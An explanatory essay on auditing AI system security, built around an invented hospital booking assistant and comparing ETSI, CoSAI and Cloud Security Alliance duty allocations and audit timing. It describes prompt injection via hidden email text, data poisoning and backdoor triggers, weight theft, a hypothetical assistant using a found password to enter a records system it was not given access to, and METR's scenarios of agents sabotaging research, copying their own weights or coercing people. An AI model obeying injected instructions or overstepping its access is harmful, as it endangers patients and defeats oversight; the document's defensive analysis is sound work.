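# Security audits of AI systems: when to audit and who should be accountable

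## What a security audit of an AI system is and who takes part

A security audit of an AI system is a documented examination, against stated criteria, of whether the system and the people who run it can resist attack, theft and tampering. The people matter as much as the software because someone trying to steal a model may find it easier to trick an engineer into revealing a password than to break the encryption. An auditor who examined only the code would miss that risk.

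Security audits are older than modern AI. The *security audit* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary includes a definition from a 1994 international standard. It defines a security audit as an independent review of a system's records and activities to find out whether its controls are adequate, whether people follow the security policy, whether breaches have occurred and what should change. The glossary's more general *audit* entry adds that the auditor gathers evidence and judges it objectively against criteria. It also distinguishes internal audits from external ones, which come from a second party (typically a customer) or from a third party with no stake in the result. An audit by an outside firm on the organisation's own behalf still counts as internal.

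### The parties, and an invented hospital

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group uses an AI assistant to handle appointment requests. The assistant reads patients' emails to the appointments mailbox, looks for a free slot in the calendar, enters the booking and emails a confirmation. The hospital group is the *deployer* because it uses the system for its own purposes and decides what the system may do.

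The software firm that made the assistant is the *application developer*, the organisation that builds a product on a model and adds instructions, data sources and tools. The firm has no model of its own, so its product sends each email to a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) on another company's servers. That other company is the *model developer*, which trains or substantially adapts the model. The product reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls another. An IT contractor runs the assistant from day to day and is the *operator*, though many deployers do this work themselves.

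| Party | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group (deployer) | Patients' emails, bookings, complaints | What the assistant may do, and whether it runs at all |
| Software firm (application developer) | Its own code, instructions and test results | The instructions, the tools, the choice of model |
| Model developer | Training data, the model's internals, text arriving through the API | The model, even while the API stays the same |
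| IT contractor (operator) | Logs, accounts, access keys, software versions | Settings, keys, the timing of updates |

No row of this table covers everything an auditor would ask about. For example, the hospital cannot inspect the training data, and the model developer does not know which calendars the assistant can write to.

Other texts divide the parties into broader groups. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), published by the European standards body ETSI as EN 304 223, has a "Developer" role that covers both the software firm and the model company, and a "System Operator" role that covers both the hospital and its contractor. It also lists end-users and data custodians, who control the permissions and integrity of data. One organisation can hold several of these roles. In 2023 the British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, warned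 in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* that having just one provider and one user was becoming uncommon. They also observed that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to judge the risks in what they are using.

This limits what an audit of one party can establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies with the most capable models, argues that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An auditor could still tell the hospital a good deal about its permissions and passwords, but the audit's conclusion would depend on the model being what its developer claims.

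### Tests, certificates and monitoring

People use "audit" loosely for almost any check on an AI system, but NIST cautions that even "audit", "inspection" and "assessment" are not interchangeable. The loose usage harms buyers who ask for an audit and receive a test report.

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, such as how accurately it extracts dates from emails or how well it writes malicious code. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any measurement of a model, system or organisation, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true. The audits they describe use both. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat a result about one component as a conclusion about the whole. For example, a model can score excellently even if three of the contractor's staff share a password.

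*Red teaming* is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) separates it from evaluation because red teaming measures how a system holds up under attack. The distinction matters in practice because an assistant could handle every honest booking request correctly and still obey an email from a thief.

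A *penetration test* is similar, though testers usually aim it at networks, accounts and applications more than at a model's behaviour. According to NIST's *penetration testing*, assessors try to get round or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. Brundage and colleagues point out that an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt shows much less, because a hostile state may have more skill and patience than the testers did. They still want active attack to be central to security audits, because testers find routes that no checklist covers. That seems right, provided the auditor also finds out what the testers could not: who receives the findings, who has to fix them, and whether last year's fixes are still in place.

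*Certification* is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, and an audit can lead to one. It is widely used for household goods, and the mark of the American testing organisation UL appears on 22 billion products a year. Unlike a toaster, an AI system keeps changing after release, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about one can become misleading within days or weeks. A mark also doesn't always mean that an outsider has checked the product. For many products in the European Union, the manufacturer makes the declaration itself, based on testing, and independent review is required only for high-risk products.

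*Monitoring* shows how the system runs today, which a certificate does not, and it can reveal that a change has undermined an earlier audit. However, it does not assess the system against criteria. Even if the contractor's software accurately recorded every action of the assistant for a year, an auditor would still want to know whether anyone reads the records.

Any of these activities can provide evidence for an audit, but that doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, based on how much confidence an audit can give.

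### Security and safety

Security concerns adversaries, whereas safety concerns harm from any cause. When the assistant books a patient for the wrong day, the hospital has a safety problem if the assistant misread "next Friday" and a security problem if it followed instructions in a stranger's email. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), therefore leaves out failures that involve no adversary, such as inaccuracy.

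The line between safety and security is not always clear. Brundage and colleagues put misuse under safety because someone who asks a model for help with a crime may not have stolen anything or broken into a system. NCSC and CISA treat cyber security as a precondition of safety. Their reasoning seems sound, because earlier safety tests are of little use once an outsider can rewrite the assistant's instructions.

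An AI system that attacks others is both a security and a safety problem. Suppose that an AI assistant, with no outsider involved, finds a password in an email and uses it to open a records system to which nobody gave it access. For the people who keep those records, this is an intrusion, and it hardly matters that the intruder was software. For the developers, it is unintended behaviour and therefore a safety failure. An auditor does not need to choose between these labels, because many of the same controls apply to both. Narrow permissions, separate networks, keys that expire and logs that the assistant cannot edit protect against outsiders and also limit what the AI system can do. The threat model, the written statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do, should therefore list the AI system among the possible attackers.

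### What attackers are after, and how they get it

NCSC and CISA count models, data, user feedback, prompts, software, documentation, logs and assessments among the assets an organisation must protect. Tools and credentials also need protection. In the hospital's case, the assets are the patients' emails, the firm's code and instructions, the connections to mailbox and calendar, the access keys, the logs, and the *model weights*, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model. Logs are easy to overlook, but a log of everything the assistant read is a second copy of the hospital's mail. Test reports are also easy to overlook, and an attacker could use the successful attacks they list.

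Some attacks happen before the model exists. In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants material in training data to change how the model behaves. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct poisoning, as when an insider mislabels images in the dataset, from indirect poisoning, where the attacker pollutes public web pages and waits for someone to collect them. Poisoning can create a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In an example from Vassilev and colleagues, a small square of white pixels makes an image classifier return the label the attacker chose. An effective trigger is rare in normal use, so a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests.

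Other attacks work on the finished system. *Misleading inputs*, or adversarial examples, are inputs that an attacker has altered to make the model err. For example, researchers have made vision systems misread stop signs as speed limit signs. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. This works because the software joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single input. Vassilev and colleagues call this form indirect and use "direct" for attacks that a user types in. The indirect form is the clearest risk for the hospital because anyone can email the appointments mailbox.

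Attackers may also want to steal training data or the model itself. In *training data extraction*, they query a model until it reproduces some of its training data. *Theft of weights* usually means copying the files, though an attacker can also work out details of a model from its answers to many queries. A *compromised component* is a library, ready-made model or other part that someone tampered with before it reached the system. NCSC and CISA advise organisations to treat a third-party model as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run commands on the machine.

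### Five phases, five different checks

ETSI sorts thirteen security principles into five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Earlier guidelines from NCSC and CISA covered only the first four phases.

A system's life is divided into stages because the attackers change over time, and so does what they can reach. Batzolis and colleagues start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who can attack, what is exposed or how an attacker can get to it. This gives them 32 stages, compared with ETSI's five. Their scheme is analytical, with no experiments to show that using 32 stages catches more than using five, and they suggest that organisations adopt it gradually. ETSI's five stages are enough to show how the threats to the hospital's assistant change.

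Decisions made during *design* affect what a later attack can achieve, even though there is no system to break into yet. Suppose the designers let the assistant search the whole mailbox and write free text in its confirmations. An attacker could then get it to look up another patient's message and paste the contents into a confirmation addressed to the attacker. Each action is legitimate on its own. An auditor can catch this from the design by comparing the assistant's permissions with those it needs to book an appointment. ETSI requires that the assistant have only the permissions it needs.

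That comparison would not find a backdoor planted during *development*. An attacker might fill public web pages with text that teaches the model to reveal confidential material whenever a certain phrase appears. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where public training data came from and how they obtained it, and the auditor examines those records.

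At the *deployment* stage, the danger is an email containing an instruction to cancel every appointment on Monday, hidden from human readers in white text on a white background. Whether the attack succeeds depends on the combination of the model, the firm's instructions and the hospital's permissions, so the model developer's tests alone cannot show whether it would work. Before patients rely on the assistant, someone has to test it with such emails, using the hospital's configuration and a dummy calendar.

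The assistant changes during *maintenance*, when an attacker can send a malicious update through the channel that delivers the genuine ones. Batzolis and colleagues observe that updates often spread automatically, without manual review. Earlier test results may be sound but describe a version that is no longer in use. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. The auditor first checks whether the version in use matches the version in the test report.

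At *end of life*, the hospital moves to another product and nobody cancels the old assistant's mailbox key. A thief who finds the key in a backup can read patients' mail, even though there is no longer an assistant to test. Batzolis and colleagues add that old weights may contain extractable data and that an adversary can claim the name of a retired model. At this stage, the auditor needs proof of deletion and of cancelled keys.

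The phases also affect one another. If a developer trains the next model on users' corrections, an attacker without direct access to the training data can still tamper with it by submitting false corrections.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

*Responsibility* means having the task, *accountability* means having to answer for the result, and *liability* means having to pay or face a penalty by law. The three can fall on different parties. ETSI's standard assigns many tasks but defines neither accountability nor liability.

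The contractor was supposed to cancel the forgotten mailbox key, but patients will want an explanation from the hospital, which chose both the assistant and the contractor. Whether the contractor, the hospital or both must pay depends on the contracts and the courts.

The backdoor is a harder case. Batzolis and colleagues hold that primary accountability passes to the deployer when a system goes into use, but that the deployer typically knows little about the decisions made upstream. By their account, the hospital would be accountable to its patients for a flaw in a model whose training data it has never seen.

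## Dividing security duties among developers, deployers and operators

An audit of the hospital's assistant starts with a list of every security control and who looks after it. A control is any measure that prevents, limits or reveals an attack, such as a cap on how many appointments one email can cancel. Without this list, an auditor who finds a control missing cannot tell who should have supplied it.

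The parties are unlikely to agree about that after a breach. According to *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026), a post by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. They can disagree without anyone lying. For example, the hospital may believe that its contractor reads the assistant's logs, while the contractor believes it agreed only to store them.

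The entries on the list need to be narrow. "Prompt injection" is too broad for one party, because the model, the product and the permissions all affect it. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) therefore breaks a system into components and aims for exactly one accountable party for each, however many share the work. This principle is sound, but CoSAI departs from it for the most autonomous assistants, where the application developer and the supplier of the agent platform share accountability.

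### Four rules for dividing the duties

The cloud industry assigns each security duty to whoever controls that part of the system. A company that runs its own data centre is responsible for everything in it. When the company moves to a rented service, some of these duties pass to the provider, as Microsoft explains in its guidance on cloud computing. In 2023, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that issues security standards, published a proposal to extend this "shared responsibility model" to generative AI.

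Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers: the platform (the model and the machines it runs on), the application, and usage (the people and policies around it). Security duties generally rest with whoever performs the tasks in a layer, so a customer that buys a finished application has the fewest duties, and one that rents only the machines and installs its own model has the most.

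The advantage of this rule is that it never gives a duty to someone who can't perform it. It wouldn't make the IT contractor responsible for the training data, for example. Its weakness is that a provider can hand control to the customer. Microsoft notes that a provider may offer a security control as a customer setting, and the duty then tends to pass to the customer. A provider could shed a good deal of work this way. Microsoft, which sells finished applications, also advises customers to start with them because that minimises the customers' responsibility.

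A rival rule gives most of the duty to the developer, because only the developer can change the model. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out this case in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), after collecting public comments on AI accountability. Developers make the critical early decisions, know things about the model that nobody else knows, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. Two commenters, ARC and SaferAI, pressed for thorough testing before deployment. ARC wanted testers to have access to fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), which usually only the developer can give. Another argument for this rule is that one improvement to a model protects every customer at once.

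Others would give most of the duty to the deployer. The Center for Data Innovation told NTIA that regulators should focus on deployers, because deployers make the most important decisions about how algorithms affect society. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that audits before deployment may miss how a system behaves in a particular setting. Deployers' choices also affect security. The hospital, for example, decides which mailbox to connect and whether the assistant may cancel bookings. CoSAI describes a customer who talked a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. How much such a trick costs the dealership depends largely on whether it has let the chatbot complete sales.

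NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable. It wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back about changes and actual effects, but it left the details of how to divide responsibility to later work.

The last rule comes from the economics of accident law and gives the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Society gets the same protection for less money, but each party knows its own costs best and has a reason to exaggerate them.

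### How the rules handle prompt injection

In the example of the email with a hidden instruction to cancel Monday's appointments, the model developer can train the model to ignore such text more often but cannot guarantee that it always will. ETSI warns more generally that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after controls are applied. Although the hospital cannot make the model more resistant, it can limit the assistant to cancelling one appointment per email.

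If most of the duty falls on the developer, the hospital may not bother with the cap. But even if the developer does excellent work and only 1% of malicious emails succeed, an attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Without a cap, one successful email is enough to clear Monday's calendar.

If most of the duty falls on the deployer, the cap is in place but nobody works on the model. The hospital can't prevent the attack entirely, because the assistant has to read strangers' emails and write to the calendar to be useful. Without the developer's test results, the hospital also can't judge how much risk is left.

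The result of the cost rule depends on whose costs one counts. The rule seems to favour the hospital if one considers only a single organisation, because setting a cap might take the contractor a day, whereas retraining a model could take months. But if 5,000 organisations use the same model, setting the caps would take 5,000 days in total, and improving the model may take less work. A more basic problem is that training makes a successful attack less likely, while the cap makes it less harmful, so the cost of one is a poor reason to skip the other.

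The control rule works better because it divides responsibility among the parties. In CoSAI's example of a similar attack, an injected instruction gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal personal information from a database. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such instructions and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud provider is responsible for keeping its customers' systems apart so that the damage can't spread. The application developer is responsible for filtering inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the personal data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and planning for incidents.

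Even this division leaves gaps. CoSAI's separate table for the kinds of text that reach a model gives the customer responsibility for the user's raw input, but in a finished application it gives the application developer responsibility for retrieved documents. A patient's email to the hospital could count as either, because the patient wrote it as a message and the assistant fetched it from a mailbox. The hospital and the software firm would need to settle who is responsible in their own agreement.

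The control rule is therefore the best starting point, and cost can help choose between parties that could do the same job. For example, the software firm and each of its customers could all build a filter for suspicious emails, but it is cheaper for the firm to build one. The hospital should keep the cap on cancellations whatever the developer promises, because the cap still works when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

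### What ETSI requires and what it only recommends

ETSI's standard was developed from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). In a consultation between May and August 2024, 80% of respondents supported the government's plan for a code that would lead to a global standard. ETSI published the standard as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard that December.

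Both texts use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The British code is voluntary, so its requirements, unlike legal duties, bind only those who choose to follow it.

The principles' headings do little to divide the work, because eleven of the thirteen principles list two or three parties to which they primarily apply. Only Principle 8, on documenting data, models and prompts, lists a single party, the developer. Principle 10, on communicating with users, lists none. The individual provisions divide the duties. The table gives the provisions that matter most to the hospital, using ETSI's term "system operator" for both the hospital and its contractor.

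| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Test models and applications for security before release | Developer | Shall |
| Test the system before deployment, with developers' support | System operator | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Both | Shall |
| Tell system operators about threats that developers cannot resolve | Developer | Shall |
| Limit the system's permissions to what it needs | Both | Shall |
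| Provide security updates where possible | Developer | Shall |
| Log system and user actions | System operator | Shall |
| Analyse the logs | System operator | Should |
| Share test findings with system operators | Developer | Should |
| Use independent security testers | Both | Should |
| Retest after a major update | Developer | Should |

Some of these paired duties leave gaps. The hospital must test the assistant with the developers' support, but the developers need not share the results of their own tests. A firm could answer the hospital's questions, withhold its list of successful attacks and still meet every requirement. Similarly, a contractor that records everything but never reads the records complies with the standard. Because sharing test results and reading the records are only recommended, deployers should make both obligations in their contracts.

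Using independent testers is also only a recommendation, so the software firm's employees could run its release tests and the hospital's staff could run the rest. ETSI does not say how much such tests are worth if the testers' managers want the launch to go ahead.

A developer may skip retesting after a major update without breaking a requirement. This gap is less serious than it looks because the software firm and the hospital still have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, which presumably includes a new version. However, they can do this only if they know that the model has changed. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers offer previews and separate versions of the API.

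A bigger problem is that "developer" covers both the model company and the software firm. Developers must warn system operators of threats they cannot resolve, but the model company's customer is the software firm, which is another developer unless it also runs the assistant. The model company may not know that the hospital exists. Read literally, the provision leaves out the software firm, the one party that could pass the warning on. The firm must, however, assess any external component it uses, so it can ask about known weaknesses before choosing a model, and its contract should require the model company to report new ones.

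ETSI improved the British code by extending its definition of a system operator to organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance. This includes the hospital's contractor, even if someone else installed the assistant. Resellers remain a difficulty because, according to the UK government, a vendor that sells models or components without developing or deploying them is probably outside the code. A hospital that bought its assistant through such a vendor would have a contract with a company that has none of the code's duties.

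### The same control, audited at two companies

In its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls, the Cloud Security Alliance separates the model company from the software firm. Version 1.1 came out in June 2026. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026), the catalogue has five roles: model provider, cloud service provider, orchestrated service provider (which supplies platforms for connecting and managing models), application provider and AI customer. The package also includes a questionnaire of 320 questions and a new group of 13 controls on model security.

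Each role has its own audit guidelines for the same controls. One of these controls is input validation, which means checking and filtering what reaches the model. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the auditor looks for defences in the model itself against several kinds of manipulation, including attacks in other languages and in images. The auditor also checks that red teams regularly attack the model and that the company acts on what they find.

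The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) would have a hospital's auditor check for defences suited to the hospital's own use of the assistant, and for red teaming in the hospital's own setting. Neither company can meet its duty by pointing to the other. This matches what defending against prompt injection requires, though it may be a lot to ask of a small hospital. The guidelines also tell auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its providers' audits.

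The Alliance is stricter than ETSI about independence. Its controls call for an independent assessment at least once a year and for periodic penetration testing by independent third parties. For customers, the penetration tests cover how they have configured the AI service and connected it to their own systems.

It also requires an audit of the allocation itself. The auditor checks that the customer has obtained each provider's statement of who does what, has recorded its own duties, and reviews the documents at least annually or after a major change in service. Under a further control, the auditor tests whether the customer carries out those duties, for example by looking at how it configures user access and manages API keys. This last check matters most, because duties can be documented without being carried out.

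An auditor should use judgement in applying the customer guidelines, however, because many of the checks on model security seem to be written for application providers. One is whether monitoring results reach the "AI Customers using the application", which makes no sense when the customer is the organisation under audit. Others require integrity checks on the model before deployment, but a hospital that reaches its model through an API has no model file to check. The auditor should reassign these checks to the software firm or the model company and record the change.

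The IT contractor doesn't fit neatly into any of the five roles because it builds no application, owns no cloud and supplies no AI platform. Its work falls under the customer's controls by default, so the hospital has to assign each task to the contractor in a contract and check the result.

### When the deployer adapts the model

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the model on two years of its own appointment emails. NTIA holds that a deployer that does this acts as a developer, and that fine-tuning can reduce or worsen the dangers in the original model. ETSI would also count the hospital as a developer, because its definition covers anyone who creates or adapts a model. The hospital would take on new duties, such as documenting its training data and keeping development in a separate environment. It would also need to protect the adapted model, because an attacker might be able to extract patients'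 messages from it.

In CoSAI's table for the platform layer, by contrast, the application developer does the fine-tuning but the model provider is accountable for it. Microsoft describes tuning on its own AI platform as a responsibility it shares with the customer.

CoSAI's view has some merit when the model company sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company decides what customers may change and could test the result. But the company did not choose the emails and may have no right to read them. It would be fairer to make the hospital answer for the data and the adapted model's behaviour, and the model company for the security of the fine-tuning service. This division would also be more useful to an auditor than just calling the responsibility "shared".

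### When there is no supplier to call

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. If the software firm builds the assistant on such a model, it may have no contract with the model's creators and nobody to contact about a weakness. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers apply less well to open-source models.

Most of the duties move to whoever chose the model. A system operator that uses a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to compensate. CoSAI makes a customer that runs its own model on rented machines accountable for all AI-specific security, yet its table assigns the model's built-in safety instructions to the model provider. That is hard to defend when the provider has no access to the customer's copy and the customer may be able to remove those instructions.

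Open weights also help an auditor because the model cannot change without the firm's knowledge, as it can behind an API. ETSI requires developers that release model components to publish cryptographic hashes (short codes calculated from a file, which change if anyone alters it). The firm can use these to check that its copy is genuine, but not that the original was free of backdoors. For every duty that a model developer would normally have, the firm should record who in its own chain will perform it or that nobody can.

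### Controls that nobody holds

Some controls are never applied because each party thinks another is handling them. This often happens with settings. Suppose the software firm adds an option to quarantine suspicious emails but leaves it off by default. The firm considers the filter delivered, the hospital assumes it is working, and the contractor has instructions not to change settings, so the filter stays off.

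A change in autonomy can also shift accountability. CoSAI grades AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) on a six-level autonomy scale. When a person starts every action, the deploying organisation has primary accountability for what the agent does. When the agent works under approval or supervision, accountability shifts to the application developer. At the two highest levels, the developer shares that accountability with the agent platform's supplier.

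The reasoning is that a person who no longer controls each action should not have to answer for it. But the hospital decides whether its receptionists stay involved, so under this scheme it could save on staff and pass accountability for the assistant's behaviour to the software firm. CoSAI reduces this problem by keeping the organisation accountable for the agent's boundaries and for the means of stopping it. The contract should go further and forbid the hospital from removing a human check unless the firm agrees or the hospital accepts responsibility for the result.

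An auditor can find many of these gaps by giving each party the list of controls separately and asking who performs each one. A control that nobody claims is probably missing. If two parties claim the same control, the auditor should ask both for evidence that they performed it last month, because each may be relying on the other to do it.

The same exercise is worth repeating inside each organisation. The hospital has to assign someone to read the logs, and its head of appointments may want the assistant to have broad permissions that the head of IT security would refuse. CoSAI observes that unapproved uses of AI thrive where responsibility is unclear between IT security, business units and outside vendors. It recommends a committee with an accountable executive sponsor and a named lead for each layer of the system. A small hospital may not need the committee, but it does need one person,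 named on the list, who can settle disputes about permissions.

### The hospital's list

The following allocation assumes the original arrangement, in which the model is accessed through an API and the hospital does not fine-tune it. "Answers" means the party that must account for the control to the others in the chain, rather than to patients.

| Control | Performs | Answers | Supplies evidence |
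|---|---|---|---|
| Record the sources of training data | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer: data records |
| Protect the model weights | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer: outside auditor's report |
| Train the model to resist injected instructions and disclose known weaknesses | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer: red-team results |
| Filter incoming emails and mark them as untrusted | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm: design documents and test results |
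| Restrict the tools the assistant can call | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm: list of tools and limits |
| Set mailbox and calendar permissions | IT contractor | Hospital | IT contractor: current settings |
| Test the assistant in the hospital's configuration before use | Independent testers, with the firm's support | Hospital | Testers: report naming the version tested |
| Replace access keys regularly and cancel old ones | IT contractor | Hospital | IT contractor: list of active keys |
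| Log the assistant's actions | IT contractor | Hospital | IT contractor: sample of logs |
| Read the logs and follow up anything suspicious | Hospital's security staff | Hospital | Hospital: dated review notes |
| Retest after a new model version | Software firm | Software firm | Software firm: new test report |
| Switch off the assistant in an emergency | IT contractor | Hospital | IT contractor: records of drills |

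The hospital is accountable for much of the contractor's work because it chose the contractor, decides what the assistant may do and can end the contract. It can still demand an explanation or compensation from the contractor. CoSAI leaves such consequences to contracts and the law.

Responsibility for retesting after a new model version is more debatable. The software firm can test the new version with its own instructions and tools, which the model developer has never seen. Such testing matters because a version that is safer in general might handle the firm's product worse. One could still argue that the developer should answer for the effects, since it makes the change. The firm needs notice to test, so its contract with the developer should guarantee a warning period and continued access to the old version until testing is complete.

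When an agent acts on its own within a set area and people handle only exceptions, CoSAI calls for testing its emergency switch every month or after each deployment. The hospital's assistant fits that description if it books appointments without anyone's approval.

The evidence for the first three controls comes from the model developer, and the hospital has no way to check most of it. The hospital can ask for an outside auditor's report, like the one listed in the table for the weights, but a single hospital may have little bargaining power over a large AI company. The software firm is in a better position to insist on a report because it buys on behalf of many customers.

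The table assigns the hospital to read the logs, although the contractor already stores them and would probably charge less than the hospital's own staff cost. The hospital has the job because the contractor's employees hold the access keys, and if one of them misused a key, the logs might be the only sign of it.

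## Choosing when to audit

The hospital knows who supplies the evidence for each control but must still decide when to ask for it. An early audit may describe a version that is no longer in use, and a late one may come after harm it could have helped prevent. If a thief has already copied the model weights, for example, an auditor can only explain how the theft happened.

Some people want the main audit just before release, some want it during development, and others want continuous auditing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI companies typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The dispute is therefore mostly about which audit should be able to stop the work and where to spend a limited budget.

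### Auditing at release

A model keeps changing during development, so an early audit result may not apply to the version customers receive. At release, auditors can examine the finished version before it can harm customers. Outsiders also have the most influence at this point, because a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to fix any problem that stands in the way. Government testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine some models before launch, and conformity assessment in the European Union takes place before a product goes on sale.

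OpenAI applies the same reasoning to many of its own models. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

The case for auditing before release is strong for the hospital, because a test before patients rely on the assistant is the earliest one that covers the model, the software firm's instructions and the hospital's permissions together. However, each party has a different release date. The model developer might release its model in January, the software firm might build it into a product in April, and the hospital might start using that product in September. An audit in January can't cover permissions that the hospital sets in September. Auditing before release also means making repairs under a deadline, and a manager who has already announced the launch date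 may prefer a quick filter to a proper repair.

### Auditing during development

In January 2025, METR disputed the focus on release in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argues that a capable AI agent used inside the company that built it could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside machines, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. Tests just before release would catch none of it. METR points out that society requires strong security from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before anyone deploys the results. It also objects to secrecy, because a company that announces a model only at release has already exposed the public to risks without their knowledge or consent.

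The risk of theft is a simpler reason to audit early, because a model's weights are worth stealing as soon as the developer has saved a useful version, which may be months before release. The argument about misbehaving agents became less speculative in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

OpenAI's policies are partly consistent with this argument. If a model under development reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, the *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. But the risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and only in some cases to internal ones.

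In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule, that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That definition concerns deployment, but OpenAI would use safety cases during training, when the only context is the company's own research environment.

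*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The safety case covers how training shapes the model's behaviour and how OpenAI contains and monitors the model. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's claims. If a new finding, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI starts a plan to pause all affected runs. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

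The dissent report is a good idea because it gives someone the job of disagreeing. But its author and everyone with a veto work for the company that wants the model, so much depends on who the auditors are. Safety cases are also an immature method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warned that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of more dangerous future systems, and that developers and regulators still had to build the capacity to review such cases. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would be a very large improvement.

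By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its new requirements slow releases. This delay is the main objection to auditing during development, and it will most disadvantage a company whose rivals skip the reviews.

### Auditing continuously

The argument for continuous auditing starts with the fact that AI systems keep changing. Brundage and colleagues want every certification to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the system, and to specify which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. If a condition no longer holds, the certification would automatically be downgraded or flagged until someone has reviewed it. Other industries have similar rules. Organisations with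 an information security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation that no longer meets the requirements after a change must apply to amend its approval.

A finding about the hospital's assistant could read: "In May, testers sent 400 emails with hidden instructions to the assistant, which was running model version 3.2 with a cap of one cancellation per email. The assistant never cancelled more than one appointment per email. This finding lapses after twelve months, or sooner if the model, the firm's instructions, the tools or the cap change." The time limit is necessary because attackers invent new techniques even when the system stays the same. Other findings can remain valid when the model changes, such as a finding that the contractor cancels old keys promptly.

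It is hard to decide which changes matter. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification for AI. If every small edit counted, certificates would expire within a week, and they caution auditors against overreacting. Monitoring detects only what it measures, so they combine it with periodic audits and with reviews after major changes.

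### Is early repair really cheaper?

Supporters of early audits often also argue that auditing early saves money. In one popular version of this argument, a mistake in a system's requirements costs 1 unit to fix immediately, 10 during design, 100 during coding and 1,000 during testing. If this were true of AI systems, early audits would save many times what they cost.

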